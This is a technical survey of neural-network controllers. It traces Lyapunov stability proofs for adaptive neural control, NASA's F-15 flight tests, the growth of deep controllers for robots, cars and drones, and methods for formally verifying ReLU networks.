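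The proof applies to any robot arm with rigid links. The Coriolis and centripetal terms in the arm's equations do no net work, so they drop out of V' even though the controller isn't given them. The network needs no training in advance. Its weights start at zero, so an ordinary linear controller moves the arm at first, and the network contributes more as it learns.

Lewis and colleagues tested the simpler network, with fixed hidden units, on a simulated arm with two one-meter links that had to follow sine and cosine curves. The linear controller alone kept the errors bounded but followed the curves poorly. The network with plain backpropagation did better, though its weights became large. The e-modification improved the tracking further and kept the weights smaller. A conventional adaptive controller did very badly on the same task when its equations left out part of the arm's dynamics.

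### What the proof assumes

The theorem requires that the controller measure the whole state and that the initial tracking error be small enough to keep the state where the approximation holds. The gain k must exceed a threshold, and the designer must know a bound on the ideal weights. The theorem also assumes that the command takes effect immediately and can be as large as necessary. Under these assumptions, raising k can make the tracking error arbitrarily small, but in a digital controller a high enough gain causes the instability described above.

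The threshold for k depends on constants that the designer usually can't calculate. Lewis and colleagues say there is no need to determine them, and recommend simulating the controller with more and more hidden units until the tracking stops improving. The theorem therefore shows that a large enough network and a high enough gain will work, but not that the chosen network and gain are large enough. Werbos raised a similar objection to the whole field in *Stable Adaptive Control Using New Critic Designs*, writing that the field's stability theorems all required very strong assumptions about the plant, and that in practice both ordinary and neural adaptive controllers often had trouble with stability, particularly on plants with delays.

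The guarantee also depends on continued learning. It keeps the weights bounded but doesn't otherwise limit their error at any moment, and Lewis and colleagues note that the weights need not approach their ideal values. If learning stops, W̃ stays fixed and nothing corrects the term W̃·φ(x) in the equation for e'. Narendra and Parthasarathy had seen this in the simulation where a model followed its plant closely until training stopped.

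One can apply the theorem without examining the trained weights, because the proof depends on the network only through ε̄ and the bound on the ideal weights. This kind of verification is very different from proving that a finished network's commands keep the plant safe.

### Fixed networks in a loop

A few researchers did analyze finished networks. They used robust control, which proves stability for a range of plants or controllers at once. The method replaces each nonlinear unit with a gain that can take any value in a known range. For example, tanh(x) always equals γx for some γ between 0 and 1. If the loop is stable for every γ in the range, it is stable with the real unit.

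Take the plant x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) again, with the one-unit controller u = −tanh(x). The closed loop is

x(k+1) = (1.2 − γ)x(k)

If γ could be anything from 0 to 1, the factor could be as high as 1.2, and the proof would fail. No proof of convergence could cover every state, because the bounded command can't stop a state above 5 from growing. But for states between −1 and 1, γ is at least 0.76, so the factor is between 0.2 and 0.44. Every trajectory that starts in this range stays there and converges to zero.

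In the mid-1990s Johan Suykens, Joos Vandewalle and Bart De Moor in Leuven developed a general theory for proving that loops with neural-network controllers are stable. They modeled the plant as a network too, so the whole loop became a sequence of matrix multiplications and functions such as tanh. In the simplest case the loop is x(k+1) = tanh(Ax(k)), where x(k) is the state vector at step k and A is a matrix. Since tanh never increases the magnitude of a number, the loop is stable if multiplying by A always shortens the state vector. The full theory allows several such layers in a row and more flexible measures of length, and it gives conditions on the matrices that a computer can check. Suykens and colleagues could also impose these conditions during training. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary for stability, and the proof covers only the network model of the plant.

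A controller that learns by trial and error may pass through unstable settings on the way to a good one. Charles Anderson, who had trained the pole-balancing networks of 1987, worked on this problem with R. Matthew Kretchmar and others. In their 2001 design, a conventional controller keeps the plant stable, and a network with one hidden layer of tanh units adds a correction, which reinforcement learning improves. Before each phase of learning, a robust-control program computes a box of weights within which the loop is certain to stay stable. The network can learn freely inside the box until its weights reach the edge, and then the program computes a new box around them.

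In the one-number example, let the controller be u = −w tanh(x). For states between −1 and 1, any w from 0.3 to 2.1 brings the state closer to zero at every step, even if w changes from one step to the next. The learning algorithm can therefore try any value in this range without destabilizing the plant. Kretchmar and colleagues' proof covers both fixed networks and networks that are still learning. But it has to allow for every combination of gains, including many that the real units never produce together, so the box may be much smaller than the true set of stable weights. They tested the method on small simulated control tasks.

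### Neural networks on an F-15

NASA tried neural flight control on a modified, piloted F-15 fighter. It wanted a controller that could keep the aircraft flyable after damage or a failure. According to a NASA fact sheet, a secondary goal was to develop ways to verify neural networks for flight-critical systems.

The first flights, in 1999, used a network that engineers had trained in advance on the F-15's aerodynamic data. According to the engineering magazine Tech Briefs, the network supplied stability and control derivatives, the numbers that describe how the aircraft responds to its motion and its control surfaces. The conventional control law that steered the aircraft then computed its gains from them. This made the network easier to check, because engineers could compare its outputs with the data it had learned from.

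The second system learned in flight. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues describe it in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*. The network used the aircraft's measured responses to alter the control gains, and in 2006 it did so while the flight control system simulated aerodynamic failures. The rule for updating its weights included an e-modification term like the one in the proofs above.

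In 2007 John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes reported on flights in which the system simulated a stabilator, one of the movable tail surfaces, stuck in place. With the network switched on, the aircraft's response in pitch generally improved, but the aircraft tended to oscillate in roll, with the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses amplifying each other. The stability proofs don't rule this out, because their model of the plant doesn't include a pilot who reacts to the controller.

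Burken and Larson (2009) begin *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results* by asking how to verify an adaptive system with a pilot. NASA relied mainly on limiting the harm the network could do. Bosworth's *F-15 IFCS Intelligent Flight Control System* lists separate software for a conventional mode and for an enhanced mode that used the research controller. Engineers checked the software and hardware against their requirements, designed ways to detect failures, and added limiters to reduce the effect of wrong commands from the network. They set an 80% limit on structural loads, and the pilots accepted sudden sideways accelerations of up to half a g.

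University groups and NASA's Ames Research Center also worked on monitors for learning networks. Researchers at West Virginia University used Lyapunov functions to watch whether the learning was converging, and Johann Schumann and colleagues at Ames continuously estimated how trustworthy the network's output was. Such a monitor can warn the pilot or switch the network off, but it can't establish before takeoff that the network will behave well.

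These precautions were enough to clear a research aircraft for test flights under chosen conditions. An airliner has to be safe in all the conditions it may meet, and its designers can't count on a test pilot who expects trouble. Werbos noted in 1998 that freezing a controller before flight can make it easier to get government approval. A frozen controller always gives the same command in the same state, so tests on the ground apply to the controller that will fly. But freezing also stops the learning that the adaptive guarantees depend on.

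### Adaptive laws for deep networks

Lewis and colleagues wrote in 1999 that extending their method to networks with more layers was not difficult, but no one published a law with a stability proof for every layer of a deep network until 2022.

The principle is the same as for one trained hidden layer. Let N(x, θ) be a deep network, where θ lists all its weights, θ* the ideal ones and θ̂ the present ones. Then

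N(x, θ*) − N(x, θ̂) = D·(θ* − θ̂) + R

where D lists the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight, which backpropagation computes, and R is the remainder. The law θ̂' = ΓDe cancels the linear term in V', as before. With fixed hidden units, D is φ(x) and R is zero.

Depth can make the remainder R much larger. Suppose a network is a chain of linear units with one weight each, so its output is the input multiplied by all the weights. The input is 1, each present weight is 1 and each ideal weight is 1.1. With two layers, the ideal output is 1.21 and the linear approximation gives 1.2, so R is 0.01. With ten layers, the ideal output is 2.59 and the approximation gives 2, so R is 0.59. The proof therefore needs a limit on the weights, usually enforced by projection, and a controller strong enough to overcome R.

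Early designs avoided most of this difficulty. In 2019 Girish Joshi and Girish Chowdhary used a Lyapunov-based law to update only the output layer in real time, and retrained the inner layers at intervals from stored data. The inner layers are fixed between retrainings, so the output is again linear in the weights that change.

Duc Le, Max Greene, Wanjiku Makumi and Warren Dixon (2022) let all the layers change in real time. They derived the update law for the output layer from a Lyapunov function. For the inner layers they derived only constraints, so the designer can choose any update laws that satisfy them. Under these conditions they proved that the tracking error goes to zero for a network of any depth. Later that year Omkar Patil, with Le, Greene and Dixon, derived the update laws for all the layers from the Lyapunov analysis. Their proof also covers activation functions with kinks,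 such as the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant. Both groups tested their controllers in simulation.

The error can go to zero despite an imperfect network because these controllers include another term, −ks sgn(e), which pushes with constant strength ks against the error, whatever its size. In the one-state plant, this changes the rate of V to

V' = −ke² + e(ε + R) − ks|e|

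If ks is greater than the largest possible size of ε + R, V' is at most −ke², and the error goes to zero. As with the earlier controllers, stability comes from the feedback terms, and a better network mainly allows them to be weaker. The constant push can wear out a real actuator because the command jumps each time the error changes sign.

In 2025 Cristian Nino and colleagues extended the approach to a broader family of residual networks, in which extra connections skip over layers. They proved that the error shrinks exponentially to a neighborhood of zero despite unknown dynamics and disturbances, and tested the controller in an experiment. All these proofs require the weights to keep adapting while the plant runs, so they don't apply to a deep controller whose weights stay fixed after training.

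## Why did controllers become deep, and how deep are they?

The stability proofs of the 1990s mostly covered networks with one hidden layer, and few controllers of that time had more than two. Neural control then declined for more than a decade. *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (Levine, Finn and colleagues, 2015) reports that most researchers replaced the pioneers' small networks with hand-designed control laws, which reinforcement learning could tune efficiently. Methods that learn by trial and error without a model of the plant generally worked poorly for controllers with more than about 100 parameters (weights and biases). In 2015 and 2016, three groups trained controllers with about 100,000 parameters or more.

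### What changed after the 1990s

Everett notes that researchers developed many of today's network designs in the 1980s and 1990s. The big improvement was in the tools: free software, huge labeled datasets, standard simulated tasks, and graphics processors that train networks much faster. In 1990, Nguyen and Widrow's 20,000 simulated truck runs took several hours on a workstation. By 2023, a workstation could simulate 100 million steps of drone flight and train a controller on them in 50 minutes.

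Deep networks also became easier to train. Backpropagation multiplies the error by the slope of the activation function at every layer. The logistic function, an S-shaped curve that many early networks used, has a slope of at most 1/4, so ten layers shrink the error by a factor of at least a million unless large weights offset this. ReLU has a slope of 1 for every positive input, so an active unit's slope doesn't shrink the error. Better optimizers also helped, such as Adam, published in 2014, which divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients so that a layer with small gradients still learns.

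Controllers came to have so many layers mainly because researchers wanted to control machines from camera images. In Tolat and Widrow's tiny pictures, a weighted sum of pixels was enough to find the cart because the cart always looked the same. In a photograph of a real room, the pixels that show a bottle change with the light, the background and the angle, so no fixed weighted sum gives the bottle's position. A deep network can find the bottle in stages, with early layers detecting edges and later layers combining them into larger shapes.

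An image also gives a controller far more inputs than a list of measured states does. Levine and colleagues' controller receives about 200,000 numbers, nearly all from the camera. If every input were connected to every unit, a single hidden layer of 25 units would need about 5 million weights. A convolutional layer needs far fewer because each unit receives only a small patch of the image, such as 5 by 5 pixels, and units at different positions share the same weights.

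### Robot arms that work from a camera

Levine and colleagues trained the seven-jointed arm of a PR2 robot to put a coat hanger on a rack, fit a block into a shape-sorting cube, place the claw of a toy hammer under a nail, and screw a cap onto a bottle. The network turns a camera image and the arm's joint readings directly into motor torques. Three convolutional layers process the image, and a fixed calculation reduces the result to a short list of coordinates, which mark where in the image each filter of the third layer responds most strongly. Three more layers compute the torques from these coordinates and the joint readings. The network has 92,000 parameters and five hidden layers with trainable weights.

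The training method, guided policy search, has the deep network imitate simpler controllers learned by trial and error. During training, the robot's other hand usually holds the target object, so the object's exact position is known. For each of several positions, a simple form of reinforcement learning finds a linear controller that uses the full state, including the object's position. The network then learns to produce the same torques from the image and the joint readings. The two steps alternate, and each round brings the linear controllers closer to the network's behavior. They can then supply correct commands for the states the network reaches, which were missing from Pomerleau's driving examples.

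Each task took 156 to 288 five-second trials and three to four hours in total. With the target in positions used for training, the arm succeeded in 100% of trials with the coat hanger, 96% with the cube, 91% with the hammer and 89% with the bottle. It did poorly when the background changed drastically or another object partly hid the target.

### An actor and a critic for continuous commands

In *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues trained networks by trial and error alone. They started from the Deep Q-Network, which had learned to play Atari games by estimating the value of every possible action and choosing the best. This is practical with a few joystick positions, but a motor torque can take any value. Even with three torque levels per joint, an arm with seven joints has 3⁷ = 2,187 possible commands at every step.

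Their algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), therefore uses two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor N computes the command. In the 1983 pole balancer, the critic evaluated only the state, but DDPG's critic Q(x, u) evaluates a state and a command together. It estimates the total future reward if the controller applies u in state x and follows the actor from then on. A reward k steps ahead counts γ^k times as much as an immediate one, with γ = 0.99. Each step of training goes as follows:

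1. The actor computes a command for the state x(k). The program adds random noise and applies the result, u(k), to the plant, which moves to x(k+1) and earns a reward r(k).
2. The program stores these four items in a memory that holds the last million steps, then draws a random batch of steps from it (64 when the inputs are measured states).
3. For each step in the batch, it computes a target, y = r(k) + γQslow(x(k+1), Nslow(x(k+1))). Qslow and Nslow are copies of the two networks that change slowly.
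4. It adjusts the critic to reduce (y − Q(x(k), u(k)))².
5. It changes each actor weight w in proportion to ∂Q/∂u × ∂N/∂w, averaged over the batch, with ∂Q/∂u taken at the actor's own command.
6. It moves every weight of the slow copies a thousandth of the way towards its current value in the main networks.

In the fifth step, the critic plays the same role as the forward models of 1990, because it converts a judgment about the outcome into a correction to the command. This example again uses the plant x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k), now with the reward −x(k+1)². Setting γ to zero keeps the example short, since only the next state then counts. A perfect critic is then Q(x, u) = −(1.2x + u)². If the actor is u = −wx with w = 0.5, then at x = 1 the command is −0.5, the next state is 0.7, and ∂Q/∂u is −1.4, so a lower command would increase the reward. Since ∂N/∂w is −1, the product of the two derivatives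 is 1.4 and w rises. Further updates move w towards 1.2, which brings the state to zero in one time step.

The critic learns all this from recorded steps, without the plant's equation. The noise is essential. If every command came straight from the actor, the critic couldn't separate the effect of the command from that of the state, which is the problem Brody found in forward models. Random draws from memory keep a batch from consisting of nearly identical states. The slow copies keep the target from shifting with every adjustment to the critic. Lillicrap and colleagues found that learning was very poor in many tasks without these copies. They also note that learning with nonlinear networks is not guaranteed to converge.

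The actor that took measured states as input had two hidden layers, of 400 and 300 ReLU units, and about 130,000 parameters. The actor that took images had three convolutional layers, two fully connected layers of 200 units each, and about 430,000 parameters. Lillicrap and colleagues used the same settings for more than 20 simulated tasks. On their scale, random commands score 0 and a planner that knows the exact physics scores 1. The state-based networks averaged 0.95 at balancing a pole on a cart, 0.84 when they first had to swing the pole up, and 0.90 at making a two-legged "cheetah" run. Results could vary widely between runs of the same task. In a car-racing game, the network learned to complete a circuit in some runs and learned nothing sensible in others.

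Later algorithms fixed some of these weaknesses without requiring deeper networks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) lists sensitivity to its settings and a tendency to overestimate values among DDPG's faults. *Refined Continuous Control of DDPG Actors via Parametrised Activation* (2020) explains that TD3, a successor to DDPG, trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates.

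### Steering a car from video

Neural networks for driving grew from three layers in the late 1980s to six in the early 2000s and nine in 2016, according to *DeepPicar* (2017). These counts include input or output layers. The three-layer network was ALVINN. The six-layer network steered DAVE, a radio-controlled model car half a meter long, which drove about 20 meters between crashes in complex surroundings.

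Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues built the nine-layer network at the chip maker NVIDIA and described it in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016). The first layer only rescales the image. The next five are convolutional and the last three are fully connected, which makes eight hidden layers with trainable weights. The network has about 250,000 parameters but 27 million connections, because convolution uses each weight about 100 times on average. It outputs a single number, the inverse of the turning radius. This number is zero when the car drives straight, and its sign distinguishes left turns from right.

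The network learned from about 72 hours of human driving. Side cameras recorded how the road looks from a car that is out of position, and a program created more shifted and rotated views. Each of these views was paired with the steering that would bring the car back into position within two seconds. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the network steered 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns onto other roads. If each takeover lasted six seconds, as Bojarski and colleagues assumed in their simulations, that is about one takeover every five minutes. The car also drove 10 miles of highway without a takeover.

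The last three hidden layers are meant to act as the controller, but training adjusts all the layers together. Bojarski and colleagues therefore say that the part that recognizes the road cannot be cleanly separated from the part that steers. They also say that more work is needed to find ways to verify the network's robustness.

*The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports that by mid-2020 the system could steer an average of about 500 kilometers on highways between takeovers, using a single camera. Its network now produced a path for a separate control system to follow, rather than a steering command. Good performance still depended on familiar surroundings. Before a public demonstration in Las Vegas, the team trained the network on the course during a rainy spell. It drove worse when the sun came out, and it left its lane after workers changed the fences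 and banners. More training data from the site fixed both problems.

### Racing drones and walking robots

The networks that control the fastest drones are small. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld et al., 2023) describes Swift, a drone that raced three human champions and won 15 of 25 races. Its controller receives 31 numbers: 15 for the drone's position, velocity and orientation, 12 for the corners of the next gate, and 4 for the previous command. It has two hidden layers of 128 units and four outputs, which set the total thrust and the rates of rotation. The network has 21,124 parameters, about a sixth as many as DDPG's state-based actor.

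Swift can use such a small controller because other software turns the camera images into those 31 numbers. A separate convolutional network finds the corners of the gates, and conventional algorithms combine their positions with motion measurements to estimate the drone's state. Swift therefore contains a deep network, but its controller is shallow.

*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) divided the work in the same way. In April 2025 its drone beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi and reached 100 kilometers per hour on the track. The controller has three hidden layers of 64 units and roughly 10,000 parameters, so it is one layer deeper than Swift's but only about half as large. The network runs on a small processor on the flight controller and sends commands straight to the motors 500 times per second. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through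 Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a single desktop computer ran the controllers of all the autonomous drones in a race.

Legged robots often have controllers of similar depth. In 2019 Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues trained one in simulation for the four-legged robot ANYmal. The controller takes measurements of the body and joints as input and has two hidden layers, of 256 and 128 units. To make the simulation realistic, they trained another small network on data from the real robot to predict how its motors respond. Kaufmann and colleagues similarly used about 50 seconds of real flight to correct their simulator for Swift.

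### Robots that follow instructions

Vision-language-action models are by far the largest controllers. They take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the apple in the bowl", and compute the robot's next movements. Google DeepMind presented an early one, RT-2, in July 2023. Its designers took a network trained on images and text from the web and trained it further to control robots. They divided the range of each command, such as moving the gripper to the left, into 256 intervals. The network outputs the number of an interval the same way it outputs a word.

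The largest version of RT-2 has 55 billion parameters, more than five million times as many as the MonoRace controller. It produces only one to three commands per second and runs on remote computers. OpenVLA, released in 2024 by a Stanford-led group, has 7 billion parameters. Its success rate over 29 tasks was 16.5 percentage points higher than that of a 55-billion-parameter version of RT-2, but it had also trained on more robot data. π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, takes about 3 billion parameters from a pretrained vision-language model and adds another 300 million, mainly to produce the movements.

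Most of this size lets the robot recognize objects and understand instructions that its designers never listed. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, attribute the progress largely to methods that keep improving with more data and computing power. They add that as controllers grow more complex, it becomes harder to be confident in them.

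### Controller sizes from 1964 to 2026

This table covers only the network that computes the commands, not critics or separate vision networks. Hidden-layer counts include only layers with trainable weights. Some parameter counts are calculated from the layer sizes.

| Year | Controller | Inputs | Hidden layers | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | Adaline pole balancer | 4 readings | 0 | 5 |
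| 1983 | Pole balancer with boxes | 162 boxes | 0 | 162 |
| 1987 | Anderson's pole balancer | 4 readings and a constant | 1 (5 units) | 35 |
| 1988 | Adaline with pictures | 110 pixels | 0 | 111 |
| 1989 | ALVINN | camera and rangefinder | 1 (about 30 units) | — |
| 1990 | Truck backer-upper | 4 readings | 1 (25 units) | 151 |
| 2015 | PR2 robot arm | about 200,000, mostly pixels | 5 | 92,000 |
| 2015 | DDPG, measured states | 3 to 102 readings | 2 (400 and 300 units) | about 130,000 |
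| 2015 | DDPG, images | 36,864 pixel values | 5 | about 430,000 |
| 2016 | NVIDIA driving network | camera image | 8 | about 250,000 |
| 2019 | ANYmal walking robot | body and joint readings | 2 (256 and 128 units) | under 100,000 |
| 2022 | Filtration plant | 8 readings | 2 (6 units each) | about 100 |
| 2023 | Swift racing drone | 31 readings | 2 (128 units each) | 21,124 |
| 2023 | RT-2 | images and text | dozens | up to 55 billion |
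| 2024 | OpenVLA | images and text | dozens | 7 billion |
| 2026 | MonoRace racing drone | estimated state | 3 (64 units each) | about 10,000 |

Since 2015, controllers that work from images or text have grown from about 100,000 parameters to billions. Those that work from measured or estimated states still often have two or three hidden layers, and some are tiny. *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Control Strategies* (2022) used a network to set the pump and valve of a membrane filtration plant. The network reached the desired flow and pressure, but at some settings it overshot and took a long time to settle.

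A large controller doesn't necessarily mean a hard task. The Adaline of 1964 balanced a pole with five parameters, while DDPG used about 130,000 for the same kind of task because its designers wanted one network size for every task.

### Does depth itself improve control?

A fair test would change the number of layers and keep the plant, the training and the number of parameters the same. Few studies do this. *Deep Learning for Robust Adaptive Inverse Control of Nonlinear Dynamic Systems*, a 2022 paper in the journal *Sensors*, at least compares networks of different depth on one simulated plant:

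y(k) = y(k−1)y(k−2)/(1 + y(k−1)³) + u(k)

A network learns the plant's inverse while the system runs, and a copy of it serves as the controller. At step 600 the plant suddenly changes, as the y(k−1)³ in the denominator becomes four times as large. The settling time is the number of steps until the output stays within 2% of its final value. A linear controller took 58 steps. The networks took the following times:

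| Hidden layers | No pretraining | Pretraining | Pretraining and momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 19 | 20 |
| 2 | 25 | 17 | 30 |
| 3 | 25 | 13 | 30 |
| 4 | 18 | 10 | 18 |

Pretraining sets each layer's initial weights by training that layer separately on recorded data. Momentum adds part of the previous weight change to the next one.

Networks with four hidden layers settled fastest in every column. But pretraining a network with one hidden layer cut its settling time from 30 steps to 19, almost as much as using four layers without pretraining. With momentum, one hidden layer settled faster than two or three. The paper treats this as a chance departure from the trend and says that neural networks sometimes behave inexplicably.

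The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of depth from that of size. Each layer of the deep networks had five units, so the network with four hidden layers had 121 parameters and the one with two had 61. A network with a single hidden layer of 20 units would also have 121 parameters, so comparing it with the four-layer network would be fairer. The researchers also chose the initial weights for each comparison by trial and error to get the best performance. The table doesn't show how much the times vary with the initial weights, so a difference of a few steps may mean little. Karg and Lucia's comparison is better evidence that depth helps, because their shallow networks used slightly more memory and still did worse.

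Several studies kept the network the same and changed only the training, often with large effects. Levine and colleagues compared their full method with a version that kept the vision layers fixed after training them to locate the target. In that version, success at the training positions fell from 96% to 70% with the cube and from 89% to 56% with the bottle. In a separate test of locating the cube, their design had an average error of 1.3 centimeters, compared with 4.75 centimeters for a more standard design with many more parameters. The way the layers processed the image therefore mattered more in this test than the number of parameters.

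The drone controllers also performed differently despite having the same structure. Bahnam and colleagues trained six for the competition, all with three hidden layers of 64 units. They differed mainly in their rewards and in how much the simulated drone's properties varied during training, and their best times for two laps ranged from about 16 to 23 seconds. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025), networks of identical structure flew real drones more reliably when they had been rewarded for finishing a lap before an opponent than for steady progress along the track.

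NVIDIA's driving project had a similar experience with a small wheeled robot. At first the robot drifted off a path after a few tens of meters. Bojarski, Chen and colleagues write that the training images included sideways shifts but no rotations, so the network hadn't learned to correct the robot's direction. Adding rotated images solved the problem.

The choice of inputs matters too. In *Design of Deep Neural Networks as Add-on Blocks* (2017), Zhou, Helwa and Schoellig used a network with four hidden layers of 128 units to adjust the position and velocity targets of a conventional drone controller. An earlier version had 36 inputs, chosen by trial and error, and reduced the tracking error by an average of 45.5% on five test flights. They used control theory to work out which inputs the network needed, and with 12 inputs and the same layers, it reduced the error by 45.2%.

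Images can supply information that no other sensor on the machine provides, but they don't improve control when the state is already available. In Lillicrap and colleagues' results, the smaller networks given measured states had a higher average score than the larger image-based ones on 22 of 27 tasks. An image-based network has to learn to extract the state as well as control the plant, and it needs its extra layers mostly to extract the state.

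A network can learn its task almost perfectly and still control a plant badly because of the plant's own properties. Zhou and colleagues simulated two stable systems, each with a network that had learned to compute the system's inverse. In the first, the network reduced the tracking error from 1.5 to about two millionths. The second had an unstable inverse, like the plant on which Narendra and Parthasarathy's control inputs grew without limit. Its network also computed the commands accurately, with an error of 0.06, but the tracking error rose from 4.2 to 27. Replacing the network with the exact formula for the inverse also made the output grow without bound, so a deeper network would not have helped.

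## How does depth make the network itself harder to check?

Some controllers fail because of the plant, but the network alone can also be hard to verify. Open-loop verification leaves out the plant and usually considers a box of inputs, with a lower and an upper limit for each one. The verifier must prove that the output meets a given condition everywhere in the box, or find a counterexample, an input for which it doesn't.

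If all the layers were linear, finding the largest value of an output over a box of inputs would be easy. A linear function reaches its maximum at a corner of the box, and we can find that corner from the signs of its coefficients. ReLUs make this harder because a ReLU with input z is linear only once we know the sign of z. We call the unit settled if z has the same sign for every network input in the box, and undecided if z can take either sign.

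Once every undecided unit has a sign, the check becomes a linear program, a problem with linear equations and inequalities that standard algorithms solve quickly. But n undecided units have 2^n combinations of signs, which is 1,024 for ten units and about 2 × 10^90 for 300. Settled units don't add to this number, so the same network can be easy to check on a small box and very hard on a large one, which can leave more units undecided.

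### One hidden layer is already hard

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that deciding whether some input in the box gives an output in a certain set, such as an unsafe one, is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP translates into it. No known algorithm solves NP-complete problems in a time that grows only as a power of their size, and most researchers believe none exists.

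In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and repaired flaws in both halves of the proof by Katz and colleagues. Katz and colleagues had used the unsafe input as the certificate without showing that it can be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which ReLUs are active, which can be checked with a linear program. This also shows that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, so the ReLUs are the source of the difficulty.

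The other half translates a logic problem called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause true. The translation represents true as 1 and false as 0, so it must exclude inputs in between. Katz and colleagues used the function ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) for this. They intended it to be at most ε only when x is near 0 or 1, but with ε = 0.1 it is also zero at x = 0.2.

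In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), the same two researchers showed that one hidden layer is enough for the translation. For n variables and m clauses, the network computes

y = Σ (ReLU(1/2 − xi) + ReLU(xi − 1/2)) − Σ ReLU(1 − tj)

The first sum runs over the variables, each between 0 and 1, and the second over the clauses. For each clause, tj is the sum of its three terms, which are x for a variable and 1 − x for a negated one. Each term of the first sum is 1/2 if xi is 0 or 1, and less otherwise. The second sum subtracts 1 for each false clause and nothing for each true one. So y can reach n/2 only if some choice of values makes every clause true. A verifier that could always quickly decide whether y reaches n/2 could also quickly solve 3-SAT.

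The worst case does not require depth, because a network with a single hidden layer of 2n + m ReLUs can already be as hard to verify as any problem in NP. But these hard networks have one input per variable, while many controllers have only a few inputs. With few inputs, most combinations of signs never occur in a wide single layer. The same number of ReLUs in several layers can allow many more combinations, as the earlier count of linear pieces showed.

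### How errors build up from layer to layer

Most verifiers try to avoid the separate cases by computing bounds. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, computes a lower and an upper bound for each unit from the bounds of the previous layer.

Suppose a network has two inputs, a and b, both between −1 and 1. One layer computes a + b and a − b. The next computes half the sum of these two numbers, which is a, and half their difference, which is b, so the two layers together return the original inputs. Interval arithmetic correctly puts both a + b and a − b between −2 and 2. It then puts half their sum between −2 and 2 as well, so the limits for a have doubled. The true range is smaller because a + b can be 2 only if a and b are both 1, and then a − b is 0. The intervals don't include this connection between a + b and a − b.

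Each further pair of layers doubles the limits. After five pairs they are −32 and 32, although a is still between −1 and 1. If we place the five pairs side by side instead, each with its own two inputs, the network has the same number of units, but the limits for each output are only −2 and 2. With this method, the error in each output multiplies with depth but does not change with width.

Loose limits can also make settled units look undecided. We can put ReLUs into the example by adding 2 to a + b and to a − b. Both are then between 0 and 4, so the ReLUs pass them on unchanged, and the next layer subtracts the 2. In the second pair of layers, interval arithmetic starts from limits of −2 and 2 for a and b, so it puts the ReLUs' inputs between −2 and 6. The verifier would then have to consider two cases for each of these units, even though they are always active.

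### Bounds that stay linked to the inputs

Linear bound propagation removes the error in linear layers by working backwards from the output and replacing each quantity with its formula in terms of the previous layer. In the example, half the sum of a + b and a − b simplifies to a, so the limits are −1 and 1 whether there are five pairs of layers or five hundred. Li and colleagues compare the procedure to backpropagation, with linear bounds instead of derivatives and about the same running time.

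Settled ReLUs cause no error either. For an undecided unit with an input z between l and u, the method encloses the bent graph between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper line connects the two ends of the graph. The lower line can have any slope α from 0 to 1. When the method computes an upper limit for the output, it uses the upper line for units with a positive coefficient and the lower line for those with a negative one. The upper line is furthest from the graph at z = 0, where the distance is r/2 if z ranges from −r to r. A wider range for a unit's input therefore means a larger error.

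To see the effect of depth, let each pair of layers pass on s = a + b as ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s), which equals s, and do the same with a − b. Each pair now has four ReLUs, all undecided. Since s is between −2 and 2, ReLU(s) is at most s/2 + 1. With α = 0, the lower limit for ReLU(−s) is zero, so the signal that replaces s is at most s/2 + 1. The same holds for a − b. Half the sum of the two signals is then at most a/2 + 1, which gives an upper limit of 1.5. Repeating this for further pairs gives the following upper limits:

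| Pairs of layers | True maximum | Linear bounds | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.75 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.875 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.97 | 32 |

The linear limits stay below 2 here because the ranges of a + b and a − b don't grow from pair to pair. In other networks, the error from one layer can widen the ranges in the next, which makes the errors there larger and leaves more units undecided.

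Depth also increases computing time. The formula for an undecided unit requires the limits l and u of its input. According to Li and colleagues, the simple method that gives the tightest limits is to run the whole backward procedure from that unit to the inputs. Every hidden layer then requires its own backward pass, so the number of steps grows roughly with the square of the depth.

### Abstraction and refinement in 2010

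Early verifiers had trouble with networks far smaller than these examples suggest. In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010), Pulina and Tacchella verified a network with one hidden layer of three units. They believed that nobody had formally verified this kind of machine learning before. The network predicted the position of an industrial robot arm's end along one axis from the arm's six joint angles, but it didn't control the arm. The positions in its training data were all within 0.35 meters of the center, and Pulina and Tacchella wanted to prove that its predictions would stay in this range too.

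The hidden units used the logistic function, which is hard for a solver to handle exactly. Pulina and Tacchella replaced its curve with a row of boxes of width p that contain it. The curve's slope is never more than 1/4, so it rises by at most p/4 over each box. A solver then searches for inputs that would let the boxed version exceed the limit. If there are none, the real network is safe too. If the solver finds some, the program tests the real network on them. If the network stays within the limit, the alarm was false, so the program narrows the boxes by dividing p by 1.1 and tries again.

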